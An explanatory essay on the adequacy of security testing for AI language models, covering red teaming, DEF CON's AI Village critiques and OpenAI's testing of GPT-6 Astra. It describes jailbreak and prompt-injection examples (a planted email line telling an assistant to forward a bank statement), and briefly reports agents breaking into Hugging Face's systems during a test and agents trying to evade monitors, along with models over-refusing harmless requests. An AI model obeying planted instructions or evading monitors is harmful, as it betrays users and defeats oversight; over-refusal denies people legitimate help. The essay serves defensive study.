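# Is the security testing of AI language models adequate?

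## How language models are tested for security

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools on these models. Security testing means attacking a model, or a product built on one, with its owner's consent, to find ways a hostile person could misuse it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attack their own models before and after release, and they hire or invite outsiders to do the same, though Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Many people who do this work, including the organisers of the hacker conference DEF CON, whose February 2025 report titled its AI chapter "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", think it falls short.

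### The model, the product and the response

The model on its own turns a prompt into a reply. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon. A tester can check that training by sending the model prompts with every other protection switched off.

Customers usually use a language model as part of a product, in which ordinary software surrounds the model. This software includes system instructions that set out the product's job, filters that scan what goes in and comes out, tools such as a browser or an email account, and permissions that limit what those tools may do. A model that uses tools to carry out a task is called an agent. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that attackers look for the weakest point, whether in the AI or in the software around it. Secure components can form an insecure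 system when combined, and good controls can make a system secure even if its components are not. A test of either the model or the product therefore doesn't establish whether the other is safe.

Testers can also check whether the organisation that runs the product notices an attack, stops it and repairs the flaw. They do this by staging an attack and watching how the defenders respond. OpenAI has done something similar with its monitoring systems. According to Kumari, it tested them on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. Training, filters, limits on tools and monitoring are all called safeguards, meaning measures that make misuse harder.

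### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a neighbour's wireless network, but reveal the method when the user asks for a scene in a novel where one character teaches it to another. Most jailbreaks work for only some requests. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of forbidden request without being redesigned for each, which makes it especially useful to an attacker.

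In a prompt injection, an attacker's instructions make a model act against its user or its operator (the company running the product). In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions in. For example, an airline might instruct its chatbot never to approve a refund without a booking number. A customer then sends a message disguised as a new rule from head office, and the chatbot approves the refund. A jailbreak is similar but, roughly, gets around the developer's prohibitions rather than the operator's instructions. One message can do both.

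In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in something the model reads while it works. For example, a woman might ask an assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. If the assistant follows that line instead of treating it as text to summarise, it sends the statement, and she may never find out. Web pages and forum posts can carry such instructions too. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attack as a major worry now that companies let agents browse the web and act for their users.

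### Red teaming and evaluation

An evaluation is a repeatable test that checks a system for known problems. It lets a developer compare models, for example by giving the same thousand prompts to this year's model and last year's. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker to find flaws that nobody has yet documented, and two good teams may find different ones. A jailbreak found by a red team can later become an item in an evaluation. In everyday use, people blur the two terms. When CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sent people to DEF CON, they heard "AI red-teaming" used mostly to mean any adversarial testing by prompt. Attendees from computer security still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks.

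The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using independent teams that played the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams with the broader task of challenging planners' assumptions. Few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later DEF CON hosted the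 largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

### The forms of testing, and who pays

The simplest form of security test uses a static attack set, a fixed list of known attacks that a tester runs unchanged against every system. Almost anyone can afford it. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) recommends a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA to firms that have built an internal chatbot on a downloadable model. Such a firm needs staff time and computing to run the tests, but it has full access to its own system and doesn't have to publish anything. Free frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK government's AI institute, and Microsoft's PyRIT automate sending each prompt many times, which is necessary because a model's replies vary at random. CSET cautions that these tools can't determine what should count as a failure.

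An automated attacker is a second model that writes an attack, reads the target's reply and tries again. Its attacks are adaptive, meaning they change in response to the particular safeguard they face. The developer pays for the testing, and most of the expense is computing. Because these programs run in-house, they can also use material that no customer sees, such as the target's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and the text of the safeguard policies.

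Human experts, either staff or contractors, do the testing that is harder to automate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method of one contractor, Scale AI. The testers agree on what counts as a violation before they begin, attack the model while it works as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and have security specialists judge whether the output is dangerous. They score the request separately from the reply, so that refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Outside testers' access to models varies widely. In an example of extensive access, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to show four independent assessors source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, with public reports to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They mainly assess whether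 the models do what OpenAI intends and whether its safeguards would catch them if they didn't, which only partly overlaps with security against outsiders.

Public competitions involve many more testers. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online Arena where contestants try to make models break their rules. Kahn reports that its autumn 2026 contest, on indirect prompt injection, offered $300,000 in prizes and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI. Arena contestants attack models in simulated environments, with the models' guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with the guardrails off, which admit only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. In DEF CON's 2024 contest, participants instead reported flaws in a single model, judged against the documentation of how it should behave,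 and had to show statistically that an input was likely to cause the bad output.

Government institutes are publicly funded, but they depend on developers for early access. For example, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to ChatGPT Agent before its release. CAISI's team learned how the system was built and later red-teamed the released version. Public accounts of this work include one from OpenAI.

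A disclosure programme gives outsiders a standing way to report flaws to a system's owner, and a bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays them for their reports. OpenAI runs a public bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as conventional security holes, including text from an attacker that reliably hijacks someone's agent. Its biology bounty is narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five forbidden biology questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI has since made this an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

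### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through most of these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), written two months later, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external release, with a safety review before each new stage. Astra went through the stages in that order, but OpenAI was tightening the process along the way, after agents in one of its tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

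OpenAI began testing GPT-6 Astra during training. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, an automated attacker called GPT-Red produced prompt injections, and OpenAI trained Astra to withstand them. A model trained this way might learn to resist only that attacker, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its static jailbreak sets from a different attacker, whose work was kept out of the training data. It also ran attackers that could adapt over several turns of conversation. If such an attacker had ten attempts, for example, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without surrounding safeguards.

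Before OpenAI employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass tests of whether it stayed within its instructions and then go through a period of restricted use. During the summer, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, a level of capability the company calls "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections.

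Testers then attacked the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI's staff replayed old jailbreaks (regression testing), tried systematic variations on them, and ran automated searches for new ones. One measured portion of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, excluding the computing used by the attacking programs. Four private firms had grey-box access, meaning a partial view of the system's internals. Through a special connection, they could see at which stage a safeguard had blocked an attempt, and OpenAI asked for the full record of each attack so that it could reproduce and fix the flaw. Gray Swan contributed an evaluation made up of 1,810 attacks from earlier rounds of the Arena competition. SecureBio, a non-profit, checked whether the safeguarded version refused dangerous biology requests while still answering harmless ones.

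Other tests in the same document could be mistaken for security tests. The firm Irregular measured Astra's capability to break into other people's systems. The UK institute had limited time to study how much Astra's written reasoning would help someone monitoring it, and could not finish the part on agents.

On safeguards, OpenAI's public system card summarizes a longer internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. The full internal report informed the company's safety advisers and the leaders who approved the launch. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced security functions to a small group. It continues to test the released model, keeps a response team on call around the clock, and can restrict or ban accounts that its monitors flag.

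### What "adequate" can mean

People who disagree about whether this testing is adequate often apply different standards. Some consider it adequate if it finds most of the serious flaws before attackers do. By that standard, it has failed if an outsider posts a serious jailbreak a week after launch, no matter how much testing was done.

Others want testing to justify a claim that the system is safe. This is harder, because a search that finds no flaws is evidence of safety only to the extent that it was thorough. Developers use tests this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor and cites the company's testing as evidence.

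A third group asks only that testing and the resulting repairs make attacks harder. OpenAI concedes in the system card that any deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and laborious to find. Sinha and colleagues recommend much the same for flaws that nobody knows how to patch. They compare these flaws to Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Manufacturers block the known Spectre exploits where they can and add layers of defence to make the rest harder to carry out.

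Suppose jailbreaking a product once took ten minutes and now takes a skilled attacker forty hours. People who wanted to make attacks harder will count that as a success, but people who were told the product was safe have good reason to feel misled. Neither group learns from this result how many other flaws the testers missed.

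## The DEF CON critique: red teaming alone cannot secure a model

At DEF CON, held every year in Las Vegas, volunteers run "villages" where visitors try to break one kind of technology, such as voting machines, medical devices or cars. The AI Village held large public tests of language models in 2023 and 2024. Sven Cattell, who leads the village, helped run both and became convinced that red teaming could not do what governments were asking of it.

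### The events of 2023 and 2024

The village organised the 2023 event with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, and with support from the White House. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *AI Needs Wizards*, davekasten writes that each participant had 50 minutes with eight unlabelled models and scored points for getting them to misbehave, and that some of the models had features deliberately weakened for teaching purposes.

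A successful entry was a single example of bad behaviour. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 6,384 entries, of which the organisers accepted 2,702. Their later findings paper, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, presents the exercise as a way to gather structured feedback from the public on bias and other social harms. According to a summary of a 2024 talk in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, Cattell called the event "misnamed" and counted himself among the people who had abused the term "red teaming". He argued that testing a model for bias or embarrassing remarks isn't red teaming because there is no adversary.

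The organisers of the 2024 event instead insisted on statistical evidence. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a developer can dismiss any single bad reply as chance, since nobody expects a model to be right every time. Single examples are also easy to get. If a model behaves properly in 99 per cent of attempts, someone who keeps trying will see a failure after 100 attempts on average.

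The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with WildGuard, a second model that screens requests and replies for harmful content. The organisers handed out a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it falls short. One claim in the card was that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* explains that staff from Ai2 and the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) played the part of a company judging the reports it received.

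Members of that panel and Cattell later wrote a case study of the event, *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). It reports 495 participants, 200 submitted reports and $7,400 in total payments. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the DEF CON Franklin report that made Cattell's criticism widely known, gives the total as $7,850, shared among 48 people.

Many of the hackers found one way in and reported it, as they would have with ordinary software. The panel usually sent such reports back, because one more example of a known kind of failure didn't show that the model's card was wrong. After half a day, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that made the model violate its card. They then judged all the reports again and paid more than twenty of the small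 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Since participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, the organisers stopped paying for single ones. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who complained about both the original rule and this change, then learned to collect evidence of wider failures and left with $2,350.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls that he earned his first bounty with a jailbreak, then realised after talking to an organiser that he should be attacking OLMo's model card. The card made broad claims about the model's abilities but didn't mention legal advice. He posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, and OLMo invented their contents. He submitted eight such prompts, then wrote twelve more when the panel asked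 for twenty. His report led to a new warning in the card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified person.

### Cattell's argument

DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the conference and the University of Chicago, published the Almanack in February 2025. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* reported on it shortly afterward, during an international AI summit in Paris. The AI chapter contains an abridged essay by Cattell, between an overview and a policy conclusion by the editors. The following account of his reasoning also draws on the documents behind the 2024 event.

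1. A flaw in a model is behaviour outside what its developer intends.
2. Developers' documentation does not make clear what they intend.
3. No single team can test more than a small part of what users might type.
4. So a model that has passed every test before release still has flaws that nobody knows about, and outsiders who find them have no agreed standard to report them against.

The 2024 organisers took their definition of a flaw from an earlier paper by Cattell and two colleagues. A typical model card lists scores on benchmarks (standard tests) without stating what the model is for. If a hospital then finds the model useless for summarising patients' notes, it has no flaw to report, because the hospital itself chose that use. DSRI's *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* concludes that, under this definition, language models with such cards "cannot be flawed".

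Cattell argues that even the largest companies can't afford to build and maintain data sets for every use and every restriction. He says a small team at Microsoft, Stanford or a government agency will always miss something. He also thinks that when policymakers demand red teaming, developers mostly run evaluations instead and publish the results.

He proposes that developers start by writing down the uses they want to support and the restrictions they want to impose, rather than by listing possible harms. They should agree on common formats for evaluations, so that one team can run and check another's. They should also run disclosure programmes that accept reports of flaws in the evaluations as well as in the models. Each report should give statistical proof that a protection is too easy to break in a situation the developer meant to cover.

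Cattell writes that the goal is to make any break "expensive and short lived". He does not want to abolish red teaming, and he doesn't expect anyone to build an unbreakable model. His standard is close to that of people who ask only that testing make attacks harder, but he also wants breaks to be brief. A developer can make attacks harder before release, and there is evidence that some have. But a break is short-lived only if someone notices it, tells the developer and gets it fixed, and tests that ended before the launch can't help with that. This is probably the strongest part of his case, and it holds whether or not one accepts his definition of a flaw.

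### What the editors added

The editors came up with the title "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", while Cattell's essay has the milder heading "We Need to Integrate and Unify for Security". Adam Shostack, a security consultant, writes in the Almanack's introduction that hackers speak with a frankness rare in Washington. In *The DEF CON 33 Hackers Almanack* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), he says he edited the following year's edition "again".

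The editors also go further than Cattell in their policy conclusion. They want the industry to move beyond "penetrate and patch", in which testers break a finished product, engineers fix the flaws, and the cycle repeats. They prefer "secure by design", an approach promoted by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which engineers choose a design that makes certain kinds of flaw impossible or at least rare.

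The Almanack's next chapter contrasts two projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In one, competitors built AI systems to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. The systems found 22 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 15 of them. The other project, TRACTOR, aims to translate programs from the programming language C into Rust, a language that rules out a whole class of memory errors. DEF CON Franklin's editors compare the competition to red teaming and ask where AI's equivalent of TRACTOR is.

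The editors don't propose a way to secure the model itself, and nobody else has an accepted one. Designers do have ways to protect the product around the model. An assistant that can read a mailbox but has no permission to send mail can't forward a bank statement to a stranger, whatever instructions it reads. The editors are less interested in this kind of protection than in improving the models themselves. They suspect that AI companies prefer to talk about complete systems to protect trade secrets.

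Cattell's remedy doesn't entirely match the editors' conclusion, because disclosure programmes and bounties are also a form of penetrate and patch, with more participants and better records. He wants more people to test models by attacking them, and to keep doing so for as long as the models are in use, although the chapter's title alone might suggest that he wants less of this testing.

Attacking a system can also expose a bad design, as it did in 2024. While judging reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of blocking the reply. The obvious repair is to change the design so that the system gives a fixed refusal the model can't override. Participants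 couldn't see how the two models were connected, but their jailbreaks led the panel to the fault.

### The comparison with medical devices

Cattell takes his model of regulation from medical devices. As he describes it, the law requires only vague "best efforts" from manufacturers before a device goes on sale, but sets detailed requirements for how they handle reports of flaws. He would regulate AI the same way. Red teaming could count towards a developer's best efforts, with the details left to the developer, while the rules for disclosure would be specific. This follows from his view of unknown flaws, since a regulator can't specify in advance the test that will find them but can require a company to accept reports and respond to the people who send them.

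The editors object to this account a page later, noting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published 48 pages on device cybersecurity, much of it on secure architecture and on working out who might attack and how. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because the 48 pages are guidance, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. Still, judging by the guidance, the work before sale seems more substantial than "best efforts" suggests, and a regulator who copied only the disclosure half of the arrangement would end up with a weaker system.

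The Almanack's chapter on biology and medicine reports that hackers at the 2024 conference found 42 vulnerabilities in 25 medical devices in 20 hours. A tester who goes by v3ga complained that the FDA had accepted devices after he reported critical flaws in them, and that manufacturers considered each flaw in isolation, without asking what an attacker could do once inside a hospital's network. These are one tester's experiences, but they show that a required reporting channel doesn't guarantee a good response.

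Devices also have a narrower range of uses than chatbots, which matters for Cattell's definition. An infusion pump has one purpose, so its maker can state what counts as a malfunction. According to its model card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model.

### Whether a flaw needs a specification

People don't need a model card to see that something has gone wrong when a hidden instruction gets an assistant to send its user's bank statement to a stranger. In computer security, the general idea of a vulnerability has long covered ways for an attacker to steal data, alter it or take control. The village's organisers accepted this. They noted that bias and similar harms fall outside the definitions used by MITRE, which runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and CERT, which coordinates the handling of reports. They chose the word "flaw" to include these harms too.

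A specification matters more when the harm comes from what the model writes. Cattell's example is a model that should help people program in JavaScript without helping criminals write malicious code, though the same code may be useful to both a security tester and a thief. McGregor and colleagues faced this problem repeatedly when judging reports. Whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on the country, since some religious images are taboo in one place and welcome in another. Without a statement of what Ai2 intended, the judges would have had to rely on their own opinions.

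But if flaws are defined by the developer's stated intentions, the developer can remove a flaw by changing the statement. The 2024 event rewarded this by paying the larger bounty to participants who showed that the card needed to change. Shea-Blymyer's prize-winning report led to a warning about legal advice, but OLMo presumably went on inventing statutes. The warning may help an honest lawyer, but it does nothing to stop someone who misuses a model on purpose. A developer could also keep the number of flaws low by promising very little. The organisers avoided that problem by making deliberately unachievable claims for OLMo, which a commercial developer has no reason to do.

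### What developers now publish

Cattell's complaint about documentation is more out of date than the rest of his argument. OpenAI published the Model Spec, a long statement of how its models should behave, in May 2024, nine months before the Almanack came out. Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution, which it replaced with a much longer version in January 2026. Both cover prompt injection. Under OpenAI's document, instructions inside web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority by default. Under Anthropic's, Claude should treat instructions in a document that a user shares as information, not as commands. An outsider who hijacks an agent through a web page can therefore cite a written rule that the model broke.

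Unlike the 2024 card, these documents consist mostly of principles and examples, which are harder to test than a promise to refuse 95 per cent of some kind of question. If a hacker shows that a model obeys a planted instruction once in 500 attempts, the model has broken the rule, but a tester can't tell from the rule whether the developer considers that rate acceptable. Developers publish measured rates separately, in system cards, but numbers have limits too. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a 95 per cent refusal rate in testing would hold for his own use of a model, and whether a rate of 90 per cent for questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card.

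The developer of a model also cannot write the whole specification for a product built on it. An airline that builds a refund chatbot has to decide which refunds the chatbot may approve. McGregor and colleagues conclude from the trouble with WildGuard that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system, because small changes in how its parts fit together can undo its protections. Cattell called the documentation "fragmented", which is still a fair description even though OpenAI and Anthropic now publish much more of it.

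### Whether unlimited inputs make models different

Nobody can test every input to a language model or to ordinary software. A web browser, for example, has to cope with any page that anyone might write. The Almanack itself includes an example in SQLite, a widely used database program. Engineers had audited it for years before a Georgia Tech team in DARPA's challenge used AI to find a flaw that everyone had missed. SQLite's maintainers released a fix in about a week.

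The more important difference is that a flaw in a model is harder to remove. The maintainers of SQLite could find and change the faulty code, which blocked every attack that relied on it. A model has no faulty line to correct, so its developer can train it to refuse the attack or add a filter that recognises it, but a reworded version may still get through. Cattell's argument would have been stronger if he had relied on this difference instead of the number of possible inputs.

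Cattell's conclusion that unknown flaws remain after testing is sound in any case. Automated attackers like those OpenAI ran against GPT-6 Astra can try far more inputs than the small teams he had in mind, but they still test only a sample of all possible inputs. How much this matters depends on how serious the remaining flaws are and how hard they are to find, and his argument doesn't address either.

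### What the remedy would cost

The 2024 event also tested the disclosure programme that Cattell recommends. It showed that the approach can work, since people with no background in evaluating models learned to write useful reports within two days. According to DEF CON Franklin, the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. But running the event took a great deal of labour. McGregor and colleagues liken judging each report to a small peer review, and doubt that the event would have succeeded without staff helping participants in person. For an online programme, they recommend filtering people by their record of past reports and publishing successful reports as examples for newcomers.

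The village's organisers had warned of some of this trouble before the event. They said that the US government's National Vulnerability Database was already failing to keep up with ordinary reports, that statistical arguments about a model's intended behaviour would take longer to review, and that both sides could use statistics to mislead.

The demand for statistical proof also suits some problems better than others. It makes sense for a claim about how often a model gives toxic replies, where one bad answer in a thousand may be tolerable. But if an agent can be tricked into leaking a confidential file, one success may ruin its owner, so a single reproducible demonstration should be enough to get the developer's attention. Cattell allows for this better in his essay than the event's rules did, because he asks for proof that a protection is too easy to break, which depends on the attacker's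 effort as well as the model's average behaviour.

Shostack raises a different doubt in the Almanack's appendix, suggesting that the arguments for reporting flaws privately before publishing them may apply differently to AI. Hackers usually give a software company time to prepare a fix before they publish a flaw, because publication puts customers at risk until they install the fix. With many AI systems, only the company running the system needs to fix anything. This affects when outsiders should publish, but it gives developers no reason to go without a reporting channel, and several now have one.

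### The 2026 Almanack

The second Almanack covers the 2025 conference. In announcing it, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) called global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative" and said the Almanack calls for trusted, non-governmental bodies to set new ones because industry has failed to. The emphasis had moved to what AI can do for attackers. At the conference, researchers showed AI agents finding unknown software flaws and cloning the voices of air traffic controllers. These demonstrations make security more urgent, but they don't show how good red teaming is, and the announcement gives little other evidence that the standards are "performative".

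In May 2026, Jake Braun, who co-founded DEF CON Franklin, said in Forcepoint's *Bridging Hackers and Government* that the team had first planned to call the new chapter "AI Red teaming is still bullshit". They dropped the idea because the title would have been confusing next to the news that AI was doing well in hacking competitions. Braun explained the original title by saying that nobody could define what a red team was attacking. It might be the ChatGPT app on a phone, the data centre, the model or its training data. Cattell was more concerned that nobody had defined how the model should behave.

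Braun proposes that companies, government, academics and hackers write security standards for AI together. He would like the standards to be a short list of basic measures, closer to the 18 controls published by the Center for Internet Security than to the longer cybersecurity framework from the US standards agency NIST. Courts could then treat the list as the level of care that a company owes its customers. This would give customers something to enforce, which neither red teaming nor a model card does at present. But the list would cover only known problems, so companies that followed it would still need a way to find new ones.

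## The critique that testing is ill-defined and too narrow

Others had complained before Braun that nobody could define what a red team was attacking. In January 2024, a year before the first Almanack came out, a group at Carnegie Mellon University published a review of what companies and researchers did when they said they were red teaming. President Biden had recently signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times and required federal agencies to write guidelines for it. The order described red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, but didn't specify who should look for them, which flaws mattered, or what a developer should do about any they found.

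### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines public accounts of six red-teaming exercises. Five covered a single model or product (Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude), and the sixth was the 2023 event at DEF CON. The paper also surveys 104 research papers and reviews comments that companies, academics and members of the public sent to NIST.

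The six exercises had little in common. Anthropic looked for risks to national security in Claude 2, while other organisers set the much broader goal of finding "harmful" behaviour. In two cases, testing lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, they kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so such an exercise could miss a model's less obvious weaknesses.

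Reporting varied just as much. In three of the six cases, the organisers published examples of the bad behaviour they had found. In one of these, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. Nobody published the full cost, which makes it hard for an outside group to judge whether it could afford similar testing.

All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend withholding one because of their employer's interests, and that outside testers lack the power to insist on it. Fixing a flaw and then releasing the model is a good outcome, but the public accounts often left it unclear whether the fixes had worked. Developers do now sometimes delay models, as when OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release.

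The research papers were no more consistent. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could plant material in the model's training data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues thought this balance was wrong. They put bomb-making instructions in the disputed group because related information is on Wikipedia. They acknowledged, though, that a researcher who gets such an answer has still shown that the safeguard is weak. They also noted that training against disputed harms had made some models refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to buy a can of Coke.

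Developers mostly did not respond to researchers' reports. In one exception, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first reporting the problem. Sinha and colleagues add that Google later released models with the same flaw.

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase more narrowly than their subtitle, "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", might suggest. They object to companies and officials who offer red teaming as the answer to every worry about a model, but they don't call the testing itself useless. In all six cases, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed. They acknowledge that they couldn't see everything companies did in private,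 so their evidence supports the claim that outsiders couldn't tell good testing from bad in 2023, but not the stronger claim that the testing was bad.

They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer. Before the exercise, organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, who the imagined attacker is and how much risk they will accept. During it, they should check whether the testers have the resources a real attacker would have. Afterwards, they should name the person responsible for repairs and explain how anyone will know the repairs worked. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra answers several of these questions, but it omits enough that readers must take a good deal on trust.

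### Testing the model and neglecting the system

Majumdar and colleagues have a different complaint, that AI companies mostly attack systems they have already built, whereas military red teams challenged a plan before anyone acted on it. They also say that companies usually attack the model and pay little attention to the software, staff and users around it.

They propose dividing red teaming into two levels. Micro-level red teaming is the familiar kind, in which testers look for the model's limits. For this level they borrow from *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). *Summon a Demon and Bind it* draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models when formal red teams for them barely existed, and sorts their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system through seven stages of its life: inception, design,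 data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement it asks what will happen to the stored data.

The development stage best shows what macro-level red teaming would add. An airline might build a refund chatbot on a downloaded model and use a free software library to read customers' receipts. A macro-level red team would start by asking where these parts came from and who can change them. It would check whether someone could replace the model file with a tampered copy without the airline noticing, and whether the airline's computers would automatically install the library's next update if a criminal had slipped malicious code into it. The team would then examine the connection between the chatbot and the booking system, where an intruder might alter a refund request after the chatbot has sent it.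 It would also check whether corrupted training data could have damaged the model in ways that show up only later. A tester who spent a month typing prompts into the chatbot would probably miss all of these problems, since the chatbot might behave perfectly throughout.

This is a good argument for looking beyond the model, but it is less clear whether all of this work should be called red teaming. Companies already have privacy lawyers, auditors and engineers who are supposed to handle much of the work in the seven stages. A definition that covers everything from the first meeting to the deletion of backups makes the term even looser than Feffer and colleagues found it. Majumdar and colleagues also did not try their framework on a real system.

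In their conclusion, they admit a more basic difficulty. Much of their advice comes from computer security, and they say its methods may not transfer to AI because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting. For example, a clean retest is weaker evidence that a repair worked than it would be for ordinary software, because a model's replies vary and a reworded attack may still get through.

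Some companies view security testing more broadly than this critique suggests. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes AI red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems. The paper also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work.

### What testers say about the job

Most public accounts of red teaming come from the companies that commission it, but two teams of researchers have interviewed the people who do the testing.

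*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China, recruited through social networks and then through the participants' own contacts. The group included in-house testers, contractors, engineers, a product manager and five university researchers. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven said testing began only after engineers had finished the software, and four said it came just before release. Serious flaws are harder to deal with by then. One contractor's team, testing a weather prediction system, found a way to pause the sensors that fed it. They also got the system to produce fake disaster reports, which the managers at first thought might make good publicity. Once the managers understood the problem, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture,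 and the defenders could not fix it. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

Other participants described work that involved very little searching. For a government chatbot, an outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. This was an evaluation for known problems, whatever the organisers called it. An employee of an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-worst in the industry at complying with safety rules because regulators would pursue only the worst. One project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers.

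Familiarity caused problems too. One participant said that in-house testers know how their colleagues trained the model, so they look for flaws where those colleagues expect them to. A manager told another participant's team to skip any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky, and regression testing like OpenAI's is meant to check it.

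Nobody can estimate from 17 interviews how often managers suppress findings. Participants who recruit one another may share employers or grievances, the researchers heard only the testers' side, and the keyword lists reflect China's rules on content. Still, these accounts describe how a client can tell a team to stop after the team has done its job well and found a serious flaw, which a company would be unlikely to put in its own report.

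For the other study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who make attack sets. They searched sites where researchers share data and code, and listed 107 people who had worked on red teaming data. They invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations, and 22 accepted. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and only three came from industry.

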